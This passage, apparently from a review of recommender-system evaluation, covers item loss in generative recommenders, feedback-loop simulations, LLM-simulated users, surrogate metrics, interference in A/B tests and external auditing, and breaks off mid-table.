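The old pipeline was easier to diagnose because engineers could test its stages separately. When they removed its ranking stage, orders fell by 39%. In an offline test, the top 350 products before ranking included 76% of the items people had bought. After ranking, the top 350 included only 52%, although ranking moved the bought items much closer to the top. Ranking was therefore essential, but it also lost many good products. OneSearch has no separate ranking stage that engineers could remove, and no list of candidates from an earlier stage that they could inspect.

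Engineers can still compare results for different groups. With OneSearch, the click-through rate rose by 3.3% for new products and 2.3% for established ones, and it rose in 28 of the 30 largest industries. If the rate had fallen for new products, engineers could have seen the drop in these figures but not its cause.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *GenPage* that using a single model to build Netflix's homepage raised the company's main engagement metric by 0.24%, but also unintentionally changed the balance between new and established titles and between series and films. They suspect that the model's more precise personalisation exposes flaws in parts of the old system that it still uses, such as the formula for rewarding engagement, but they had not confirmed this cause. Because the model still chose from the old system's candidates in this test, engineers could at least check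 whether a missing title had been available.

Platforms can use these models and still keep some intermediate records. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) replaced three separate models with one that still works in three stages, and the value of sales per user rose by 9.7%. Tencent uses a generative model only as an extra source of candidates for its existing pipeline (*TGR*, 2026), so engineers can compare it with the other sources.

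Engineers can also trace where a generative model loses an item. The model can return an item only if beam search keeps the beginning of the item's code at every step (*APAO*, 2026), much as a video must pass every stage of a pipeline. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to Amazon review data, using cases in which a separate recommender had put the user's actual next product in its top ten. After the third token, a generative model called TIGER could still return only 30% of these products.

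*Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) describes giving the model the correct first tokens of a product's code. If the model then finds the product, it had chosen the wrong broad group, and if it still fails, it can't complete the code. For products missing from the training data, the correct first tokens often weren't enough. *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (2026) compares the search results with the exact top ten by the model's own scores. This separates items the model scored poorly from items lost because the search kept only some partial codes.

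Tokens are harder to interpret than stages because they have no fixed meaning. When Wang, Li and colleagues changed only the order of information in product descriptions, such as by putting the title last, 38% of products received a different code. A product may therefore disappear at the third token partly because of how its description is formatted.

Repairing the step that loses the most items doesn't always improve results the most. Wang, Li and colleagues used another recommender's rankings to keep promising codes in the beam search. For office products, this alone barely changed TIGER's nDCG, from 0.0949 to 0.0950. Using the same rankings only to reorder the finished list raised it to 0.1035, and doing both raised it to 0.1074, so keeping more products helped noticeably only when the list was also reordered.

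## Feedback loops and simulations of long-term use

Survival rates and exposure scores describe a system at one moment. A system that looks acceptable then can still concentrate attention over the following months, because the items it shows influence what users choose, and the system is then trained on those choices. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose a music service has two songs that listeners like equally. By chance, song A has 52 plays and song B has 48. Each week, the service trains on all plays so far and puts the song with more plays first. Then 100 listeners each play one song, and 70 of them play whichever is first.

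| | Plays of A | Plays of B | A's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| After 1 week | 122 | 78 | 61% |
| After 3 weeks | 262 | 138 | 66% |
| After 10 weeks | 752 | 348 | 68% |

A's share approaches 70%, although nobody prefers it. If B had started with the 52 plays, B would have pulled ahead in the same way. A's lead grows because a difference of four plays is enough for the service to rank it first for every listener. If the service had put A first for only 52% of listeners, A would have received about 51 of the next 100 plays, and its share would have fallen slightly.

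An offline test would make this service look better each week. If researchers hid some of the plays at random and checked how often they matched the service's first choice, the score would rise from about 0.52 at the start to 0.68 after ten weeks. The score rises because the service's ranking has made listeners easier to predict, even though the service has learned nothing about them. Two services with the same score today can also develop very differently, because the score doesn't measure how users will react to the next recommendations.

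Few outside researchers can follow a real platform for years, so many simulate the feedback loop instead. They start with real or synthetic data, write rules for how users choose, and let the system recommend and retrain many times.

### What earlier simulations found

Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015), in *What recommenders recommend*, showed that algorithms with similar accuracy can recommend very different items. On film ratings, the top-ten lists of two algorithms, BPR and Funk-SVD, overlapped by only about 6% on average. BPR favoured films that many people had rated, while Funk-SVD favoured films with higher ratings. In a simulation, some algorithms reinforced the popularity of blockbusters, an effect that their accuracy scores would not have revealed.

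*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies whether the feedback loop makes users' choices more alike. It simulates 100 users with fixed tastes, who choose items partly by taste and partly by position in the list. It measures the similarity of two users' choices by dividing the number of items both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. For example, two users who have each watched ten films, with four in common, score 4/16 = 0.25.

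When a system trained only once, users with similar profiles became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When it retrained every round, they became more alike than they would have with an ideal recommender that knew their true tastes, without getting items they liked more. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to converge the most.

Part of this result depends on which users the researchers compare. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the algorithm considered most similar, and these pairs changed whenever the algorithm retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that another definition of homogenisation is just as reasonable, and finds that it produces very different results in a nearly identical simulation. However, Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs of users, and every system except random recommendation still made them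 more alike. The evidence for convergence across the whole population therefore seems stronger than the evidence for convergence among like-minded users.

Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Consumption and Performance*, varied how much users relied on recommendations and found a "performance paradox", in which the more users rely on the system, the less useful it tends to become in the long run. Heavier reliance led users to more relevant items, but it also made their choices less varied and slowed the system's gains in accuracy. A likely reason is that people who choose only from the list never reveal what else they would have liked. When users combined personalised recommendations with popular items, however, the relevance of what they consumed improved substantially over time.

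### Fifty rounds with eight algorithms

A more recent simulation also tested whether corrections for popularity bias keep working. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, compared eight algorithms:

- UserKNN and RP3β, which use similarities or links between users and items
- EASE and SLIM, which are linear models
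- BPRMF and iALS, which describe each user and item by a short vector
- NeuMF and Mult-VAE, which are neural networks

In each round, the algorithm retrained and gave every user a list of 30 items. Each user picked one uniformly at random and gave it a rating drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers added these ratings to the data before the next round. They ran each simulation five times and averaged the results.

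| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings at the start | Ratings added in 50 rounds | Simulated share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 571,531 | 297,450 | 34% |
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 52,764 | 44,350 | 46% |
| Epinions | 8,485 | 8,462 | 300,017 | 424,250 | 59% |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 104,546 | 531,550 | 84% |

The last two columns follow from the number of users. By the end, most of the Epinions and Amazon Music data came from the simulation, so the results for those datasets depend heavily on its assumptions about users.

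The next table shows roughly how far the scores ranged across all algorithms and rounds on two of the datasets:

| Metric | MovieLens-1M | Epinions | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Generally up, but not for NeuMF |
| Items recommended to anyone | 500 to 2,500 | near 0 to 8,000 | Down for several algorithms, including EASE and SLIM |
| Gini index | 0.64 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.85 | Up overall for every algorithm |

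iALS was the most accurate in the long run, but it and EASE covered little of the catalogue. Mult-VAE and UserKNN covered much more with medium to high accuracy, so they may be a better compromise for a platform that cares about both. The rise in nDCG is not good evidence that recommendations improved. The test data were a random fifth of all ratings, including the simulated ones, so an algorithm earned credit for predicting choices from its own earlier lists, as in the example with two songs.

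Concentration rose in every case except NeuMF on MovieLens-100k, where choices became steadily more diverse. On Epinions and Amazon Music, RP3β spread choices more evenly at first, but then the trend reversed, and on Amazon Music diversity fell significantly. A simulation that stopped after the first few rounds would have missed this reversal.

The recommended items also became more popular much faster than they would have with random recommendations. On Epinions, 8,485 users each add one rating per round to 8,462 items, so random recommendations would give the average item about one new rating per round. On MovieLens-1M, they would give it about two. But random recommendation is a weak baseline, because people who choose for themselves also tend to pick popular items. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the growth the algorithms caused.

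The researchers tested two ways of re-ranking the lists. xQuAD gives more places to less popular items, and a form of calibration matches the popularity of the recommended items to that of the user's past choices. On MovieLens-1M, both reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but the effect was notable only with a high weight (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). xQuAD often worked better than calibration. On Epinions, the effects were sometimes small even with high weights.

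Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that such corrections can have a sustained effect, meaning that the corrections kept working while the system applied them in every round. The researchers didn't test whether the benefit would last after a platform switched the corrections off.

### What could change if users chose differently

The simulated users were as likely to pick the last of the 30 items as the first. Chaney and colleagues instead gave the item at rank n a weight of n^−0.8, which roughly matches how clicks fall with rank. If users chose in proportion to this weight, the first item would get 18% of choices and the top five 47%, compared with 3.3% and 17% under equal probabilities. An algorithm that puts hits at the top and obscure items further down would then concentrate attention much faster and lose some of its advantage over an algorithm with less varied lists.

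Users who choose by taste could weaken the loop instead, since they can ignore a popular song they don't like. A useful way to test this is to run the same model twice, as *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) does, once with users who choose recommendations at random and once with users who choose what they prefer. The comparison is meant to explain how an algorithm can lead users who follow its recommendations blindly to niche content without making that content more widely consumed.

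The assumption about ratings matters for a similar reason. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, practically no rating falls below 3, and every choice counts as a sign of interest. The system therefore gets almost no evidence that a recommendation was bad. Real users skip songs and return products, and this feedback could correct some of the system's mistakes.

The re-rankers' success is the result most likely to change with real users. When xQuAD adds an obscure film to a list, a simulated user is as likely to pick it as a famous one, and then always approves of it. If real users mostly skipped such films, the system would collect few new ratings for them and the benefit would shrink. The simulation also can't show whether either re-ranker makes users happier, because the simulated users have no preferences among the 30 items. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their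 model of choice is simplified and that the effects may be stronger or weaker in practice.

The finding that popular items gain ground is more robust, because it also appears in a simulation with a very different choice model. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm listening. Users follow the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and when they do, they favour the items it scores highest. Otherwise they choose from a mix of generally popular items (40%), personal favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%).

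On the Amazon data, a higher adoption rate generally made total purchases more concentrated. For the algorithm with the largest change, the Gini index rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On the Last.fm data, the changes were mild and didn't always go in the same direction. The loop's effect on concentration therefore depends on the algorithm and the market.

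The results for individual users depend on whether the comparison is between adoption rates or over time. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with a higher adoption rate had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. But at every adoption rate, users' choices became less even as the simulation went on. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop narrows what people consume.

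However, the adoption rates they tested included zero. If users' choices narrow even when nobody follows the recommender, at least some of the narrowing must come from the rules for users' own choices, which keep offering people their past favourites. The measure also excludes items a user has never tried, so someone who plays only two artists, 50 times each, gets a perfect score for evenness.

### Users built from language models

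The users in these simulations are formulas that respond to scores and popularity but not to the text of posts. Some researchers studying political polarisation have replaced the formulas with language models. Each model receives a feed and a description of a person, then selects what to share and whom to follow.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users modelled on respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The user's feed contained ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five widely shared posts from other accounts.

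The network soon split along party lines. The E-I index, which is the share of follower links between groups minus the share within groups, was −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal, with a Gini index of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 across the five runs and was almost zero in one of them.

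Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes to the platform:

- Showing the five posts from other accounts in chronological order lowered the Gini index to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts. It didn't reduce the political split, and it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- Favouring posts with few reposts when choosing those five also made attention more equal, but by less than chronological order did. It had no measurable effect on the political split or on the advantage of partisan users.
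- Promoting posts that scored high for empathy and reasoning moved the E-I index to −0.74 and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but attention became slightly more concentrated.
- Showing more posts from the other side had little effect, as did hiding users' biographies. Hiding follower and repost counts made users follow and repost more but left the network's structure largely unchanged.

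The researchers suggest that these problems may come from the basic design of social media rather than from algorithms, since they appeared on a platform without complex recommendations. This explanation fits the political split, which persisted under the chronological feed, better than it fits the inequality of attention. Half of the posts in the original feed were chosen for their popularity, and inequality fell sharply when posts were no longer chosen this way.

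### Are simulated users evidence about people?

The best argument for these simulations is that researchers can test changes that no platform would let them try, and at much lower cost than an experiment with people. Their results sometimes match human behaviour too. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 posts from Twitter and tested ways to increase engagement with news:

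| Change to the feed | News as a share of all likes, comments, reposts and follows |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 40.8% |

Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier study with people, and of similar size after the researchers divided the rise in news engagement by the rise in news exposure. This is encouraging, but the human study measured how much news people watched, not likes or comments, and the comparison covered only the addition of posts. The largest effect, from moving news to the top, had no human benchmark. People seem unlikely to devote 41% of their activity to two news posts out of 40. The language model received the whole feed as one text, so it may have given more weight to the beginning.

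The main argument against simulating users with language models is that details with no social meaning can change the outcome. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of language-model users play ten rounds of a game in which each player could cooperate or betray the other. They gave the players the same personality either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. This change in formatting shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A check with one model may therefore miss a problem that is serious in another.

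Some results are less fragile. In a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues found that the length of users' memory did not significantly affect how much they interacted with their own side. Increasing the feed from five to ten posts raised the share of interactions within the same side from 54% to 57%. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same broad patterns, so those patterns are less likely to be purely an accident of formatting.

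Language models also differ from people in ways that matter for simulating polarisation. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one study in which language models tracked observed polarisation better than older mathematical models did, but another in which they drifted towards agreement unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias. In a simulation of Reddit, language models followed the crowd more than people do, which could exaggerate a popularity loop.

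Simulations built on language models are often weakly validated. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 of them and found that only 12 used data from real people as a main check. Twelve relied mainly on people or language models judging whether the behaviour seemed human, and 14 on whether the simulation reproduced a well-known social pattern (some used more than one method). Reproducing a known pattern is limited evidence, because different causes can produce it. A language model may also reproduce echo chambers just because its training data describes them.

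Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated social network relies mostly on this kind of check, and they describe its findings as a starting point for further research. Ye and colleagues argue that a simulation needs stronger checks to support a policy than to suggest a hypothesis. By that standard, the results are a good reason to test chronological feeds and the promotion of constructive posts with real people, but not enough to conclude that changing the algorithm can't reduce polarisation.

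## Estimating long-run effects inside a platform

A platform can randomly assign real users to different versions of its system and watch what they do, so it doesn't have to simulate them. But the most important outcomes often appear long after an A/B test has ended. Changing the system for some users can also change outcomes for others, which researchers call interference, and running the test longer doesn't remove the resulting error.

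### Long experiments and holdouts

The first few weeks of an experiment can be misleading, as Facebook's and YouTube's tests of low-quality content showed. The most direct solution is to keep the experiment running. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the number of daily active users rose by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. Facebook tried sending only the most relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Both cases appear in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

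Most participants thought such reversals were rare and expected them mainly after changes to content quality, pricing or aggressive charging in games. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Published cases may exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. But companies usually stop tests that start badly, so they rarely find out whether the results would have improved. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

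Long experiments require engineers to maintain the old version and leave some users without improvements for months. A holdout that excludes a year of launches measures only their combined effect. If 40 launches together raised retention by 2%, the team can't tell from the holdout whether all of them helped a little or one did harm that the others offset. Even a holdout for one feature may not measure a fixed change, because the team keeps improving the feature and retraining the models.

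### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Companies therefore mostly rely on surrogate metrics, quickly measured quantities that predict a slow outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine several of them. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from a short experiment and records which users received the change and how all users in the experiment behaved in the first weeks. The second records how earlier users behaved in their first weeks and whether they stayed. Researchers use the second dataset to build a model that predicts from early behaviour whether a user will stay. They apply this model to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for users who received the change with the average for those who did not.

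Suppose that, among earlier users, each extra weekly visit was associated with a retention rate two percentage points higher. If a new feature adds 0.5 visits a week, the index predicts that retention will rise by one percentage point.

Besides random assignment, this prediction requires two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: the change affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. Formally, among people with the same surrogates and background characteristics, the outcome is independent of whether they received the change. This also rules out hidden factors that influence both the surrogates and the outcome.
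- Comparability: people with the same surrogates and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

Neither assumption can be tested with these two datasets, because no one in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. In a job-training programme where late outcomes were available, Athey and colleagues found that the first six quarters of data were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests.

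Surrogacy fails if the change has an effect that the surrogates do not capture. Suppose the feature that adds 0.5 visits is a stream of notifications, and it annoys people enough to lower retention by three points. The index still predicts a gain of one point, but the net effect is a loss of two.

It can also fail because of a hidden difference between users. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal users more active and puts off those who were already likely to leave. Here is an invented version with average figures:

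| | Loyal users (80%) | Wavering users (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sessions | 10 → 11 | 4 → 3 | 8.8 → 9.4 |
| Predicted retention | 90% → 95% | 60% → 55% | 84% → 87% |
| Actual retention | 90% → 90% | 60% → 50% | 84% → 82% |

Before the change, users with six more sessions had a retention rate 30 points higher, so the model predicts that each extra session raises retention by five points. But loyal users stay regardless of how many extra sessions they have. The model therefore predicts a three-point gain in retention when the platform loses two points. If the platform could tell loyal users from the others and fitted a separate model for each group, it would predict the change correctly.

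In a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts at Pandora, a music service, predictions based on ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical controls.

Adding surrogates can help. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert, which gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a surrogate would reveal much of the difference between clicks and interest. But Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification on day 7.

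Permanent changes to an algorithm keep affecting users after the surrogates have been measured, so some of their effect almost certainly bypasses the surrogates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a method for such changes that outperformed existing methods in two WeChat experiments with over a million users each.

### Learning from past experiments

Platforms can avoid the problem of loyal users by learning from past experiments instead of past users. They compare each experiment's early and late effects to find early metrics that predict later effects. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this well, and the simplest version of the analysis is biased. If one group contains more enthusiastic users by chance, its early activity and retention will both be higher, so the two metrics will seem related even across experiments in which nothing changed. One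 remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked how well a simple surrogate would have worked at Netflix. The study used the first 14 days of a metric to predict the metric's average over 63 days, for 1,098 new versions of personalisation algorithms. The prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure should be compared with the roughly 79% that always guessing "no effect" would have achieved, since about 79% of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days.

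Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none had significant harm. They included 65% of the versions that it would have launched based on the full 63-day measurement. At that rate, a company would need about 54% more tests to find the same number of improvements (1/0.65 = 1.54), but two-week tests could allow it to run up to four times as many. Short tests therefore seem worthwhile for Netflix. However, the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, and two months is too short to reveal many slow effects.

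Newer studies look for other early signs that people will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) starts with people who were active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. It looks for behaviour that precedes a lasting recovery, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. It compares each person's behaviour with their own recent baseline to avoid just picking out enthusiastic users. It sensibly treats the behaviours it finds as candidates for live tests, because someone who is about to become more active for other reasons may also behave differently.

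*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes such a test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group from late April to late June 2025. The new system was designed to encourage revisits, and clicks on revisited content rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. The gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. The test shows that a platform can raise a proxy for retention, but more revisits don't necessarily mean that more people stay.

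Sometimes a company can measure retention directly but not precisely enough to decide anything. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by a weighted average of the effect on a proxy and the effect on retention, the "north star":

a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on retention

The best weight depends on how closely the two effects have matched in past experiments and on the size of the new experiment. With the values in Chou's simulation, the approximate formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users, and 11% when each has 20,000. The exact percentages depend on the metrics' units, but retention itself should always get more weight in a larger experiment.

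### Pinterest's holdout without fresh content

Pinterest loses some engagement in the short term when it shows people new images, because it doesn't yet know which ones are good. The benefit comes later, when the best of them reach a large audience. Pinterest therefore needed to measure whether showing new images was worth it, in addition to finding where they dropped out of its pipeline. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe a system with three metrics, ordered from slow to fast.

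The slowest method is a long-term holdout. Users in the holdout group see only content created before the experiment began, while everyone else also sees newer content. The restriction applies to the home feed, Related Pins and Search, which together account for 92% of impressions.

Comparing the groups directly would be unfair because the second group would also have more images to choose from. Pinterest therefore removes an equal amount of content at random from the comparison group. Suppose there were 100 million images at the start and users have since added 20 million. The holdout group can see the original 100 million. The comparison group loses a random 20 million of the 120 million, leaving about 83 million old images and 17 million new ones. The pools are the same size and differ only in how fresh they are. Pinterest picks the removed images by a fixed calculation on their ID numbers,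 so an image missing from one request is missing from all of them.

The middle metric counts how many new images "graduate", meaning they collect a set number of positive reactions within a set number of days. Pinterest chose the number of reactions at which an image's appeal becomes much more predictable. For example, if 5% of viewers save an image, its measured save rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 20 views but only 1.4 after 1,000. Pinterest classes an image as unpopular once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is below a threshold. The remaining images are "under-explored".

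The fast metric is the number of positive reactions to under-explored images, which engineers can measure in an ordinary A/B test. Counting reactions rather than impressions matters because a team could raise impressions just by showing people poor new images.

All three metrics improved:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Benefit of fresh content for successful sessions, North America | +24% |
| Same, other countries | +49% |
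| Benefit for shopping sessions, North America | +63% |
| Same, other countries | +29% |
| Images graduating within 28 days | +41% |
| Reactions to under-explored images, home feed | +37% |
| Same, Related Pins | +27% |
| Same, Search | +13% |

The first five rows compare 2025 with 2024. The last three come from separate holdouts that measure the combined effect of launches since the second half of 2024. The session figures show growth in the benefit of fresh content, not in the number of sessions. In 2025, fresh content raised shopping sessions by 18.5%, which Pinterest describes as 5.3 times the gain for other sessions in North America. The gain for other sessions was therefore about 3.5%, and growth of 24% would mean it was about 2.8% in 2024.

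The holdout is good evidence that fresh content benefits users, and Pinterest reports that the long-term gain in retention outweighs the short-term loss. The holdout is weaker evidence that Pinterest's new methods caused the benefit to grow, because the new images may have been better in 2025. The three metrics also rose together over only a single period, which isn't enough to show that the fast one reliably predicts the slow one. To test that, Pinterest would need many separate changes with different effects on the fast metric, and a long-term result for each.

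The holdout also can't be used to measure what would happen if Pinterest hid new images from everyone. People kept uploading images during the experiment because most users could still see them. Without that audience, many would probably have stopped.

### How one group affects the other

An A/B test estimates the effect of a full launch only if each group behaves as it would if every user were in that group. On a platform, this condition can fail in at least four ways.

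Creators compete for the same impressions. Suppose 100 creators share 10,000 impressions a day, and a new algorithm raises the scores of the creators it applies to. The platform tries it on half of them:

| | Impressions per treated creator | Impressions per untreated creator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 100 |
| During the test | 112 | 88 |
| After full launch | 100 | – |

The test shows a gain of 27% (112/88 = 1.27) because the treated creators took impressions from the others. After the launch, every creator has the same advantage and there are still only 10,000 impressions, so the gain disappears.

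The groups may also share training data. Suppose a new algorithm loses 1% of clicks by trying out unfamiliar songs, but what it learns raises clicks by 3%. If the old algorithm trains on the same data, its users get the 3% gain without the 1% loss. The test then shows the new algorithm losing 1% of clicks, even though it raises clicks by 2% overall. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines this kind of error.

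A new feed can also affect the control group through social ties. If the feed leads people to like more posts, their friends in the control group may see and engage with those posts. The control group then becomes more active, and the test underestimates the effect.

Creators also adapt. If a platform promotes longer videos to 1% of users, few creators will notice, but if it promotes them to everyone, many will make longer videos, some by adding filler. A test that splits only users can't measure this, because both groups watch videos by the same creators.

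### A test that favoured the worse algorithm

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured how large the error can be on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They tested an algorithm for distributing promoted videos on about a million videos over eight days. They divided viewers and creators into three groups, and viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own group. In the first group, an ordinary test put half of the creators on the new algorithm. The second group used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one, so comparing these two gives an estimate without competition between treated and untreated videos.

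In the ordinary test, treated videos made up half of the total but received 56% of impressions, the same split as in the example above. The researchers compared the results for three measures of engagement, which they don't name for reasons of confidentiality:

| | Ordinary test | Separate worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | gain | no significant effect |
| Outcome 2 | gain | loss |
| Outcome 3 | gain | gain |

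All the gains and the loss were statistically significant. If the platform had relied on outcome 2, the ordinary test would have led it to launch the worse algorithm. Comparing results per impression didn't solve the problem, because treated videos also reached different viewers. The two audiences differed by 7% to 9% on four characteristics that predict engagement.

Zhan and colleagues also developed a correction for ordinary tests. It models how the algorithm chooses among the 15 leading candidates for each slot, then estimates what the algorithm would have chosen if all the candidates had been treated or none had. The corrected results were close to those from the separate worlds for all three outcomes. The method suits the last stages of a pipeline, where few videos compete. It assumes that creators keep making the same videos, so it can't capture how they adapt.

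### Designs that reduce interference

Platforms can also design experiments to keep the groups apart, but every way of doing so has a cost:

| Design | What it handles well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split both users and items | Competition between items | Less content per user, fewer tests at once |
| Randomise clusters | Ties within a community | Much less precision |
| Launch by region | Local ties and local creators | Very few units to compare |

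Splitting both users and items creates separate worlds like those on Weixin. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses such a split to test whether giving each new item an initial audience of 200 users keeps creators active, measured mainly by the number of daily active creators. One user can be in hundreds of ordinary tests at once, but separate worlds can't overlap, so ten simultaneous tests with two worlds each would leave every world with 5% of the users and content.

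Pinterest considered and rejected this design. Dividing every collection of images, videos and products consistently across three parts of the platform would have cost too much. Users with only a fraction of the content would also have had a worse experience. This limits how many tests can run and makes it hard to measure how a change would affect users with access to everything.

Cluster randomisation assigns groups of people who interact mostly with each other, such as the students at one university. This keeps most friends in the same version, but people in a cluster tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less information. The usual formula divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation between members. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so a million users provide as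 much information as about 91,000 independent ones. The design also needs fairly separate communities, and Zhan and colleagues could not use it because viewers and videos on Weixin were too interconnected.

Launching in some regions first comes closest to a full launch. Local creators can adapt, most friends see the same version, and the models can train on local data if the platform keeps it separate. But regions differ in many ways, and there are few of them. Suppose a platform picks two of four countries at random. There are six possible pairs, so even if the change does nothing, the two chosen countries will have the two best results one time in six. No result could therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level without further assumptions, even with 100 million users in each country. Creators with a worldwide audience also have little reason to adapt to a launch in two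 countries.

A platform can instead switch a whole market back and forth between versions, for example every day. This works for effects that appear and fade quickly, but not for retention or habits, which carry over from one period to the next.

### Why societal outcomes are harder still

Platforms automatically record whether users return, but not whether they have come to dislike people with different politics. A working group of 12 researchers discussed how to measure such effects at a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Their report appears in *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle. The group notes that logs contain some useful measures, such as hours spent reading news, but that measuring attitudes usually requires questionnaires, which are slow and expensive. Long-term studies of users are rare. One study they cite gave people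 varied music recommendations every day for 12 weeks and found that this may affect listeners' attitudes.

For political polarisation, the group suggests sampling public sentiment regularly, perhaps every week, over a long period, and warns against changing the measure along the way. Small shifts in sentiment would still be hard to detect. If people's ratings of the other side on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, a weekly sample of 500 has a margin of error of 2.2 points, and the difference between two such weeks has a margin of 3.1.

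Larger samples would solve that problem but would not show what caused a change. If hostility rises during an election year, the feed, the campaign or both may be responsible. An A/B test normally answers such questions, but polarisation spreads between people. Suppose a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts and politicians respond by becoming more aggressive everywhere, including on television. People in the control group, and people who never use the platform, hear the same speeches as everyone else. If everyone became equally hostile, the test would show no effect. Field experiments can measure how a feed changes the attitudes of the people who see it, but not how such feeds affect a society in which almost everyone uses them, because there is no similar society without them for comparison.

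The Dagstuhl group also suggests surveying a couple of hundred users and training a model to predict everyone else's answers, as platforms do with item-level surveys. Such a model is a surrogate and can fail in the same way. If the model predicts hostility from angry comments, and the platform then hides the posts that provoke those comments, predicted hostility will fall even if users feel just as hostile. Bauer and colleagues report the group's advice to compare proxies with the long-term goal periodically. For retention, a company can do this by waiting a few months. For polarisation, it would have to keep surveying people directly, including some who have left the platform or never joined.

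## Auditing platforms from outside

Companies decide which experiments to run on their users and which results to publish, so anyone who wants to check a platform's claims, or study something the company has no interest in measuring, has to collect evidence independently. This became harder when Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that access has shrunk while demand for independent evidence has grown. Boutopoulou works for a British taskforce on data access, but few researchers would disagree.

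### What outsiders can observe

Without the platform's help, researchers mostly rely on four sources:

| Source | What researchers observe | What is missing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
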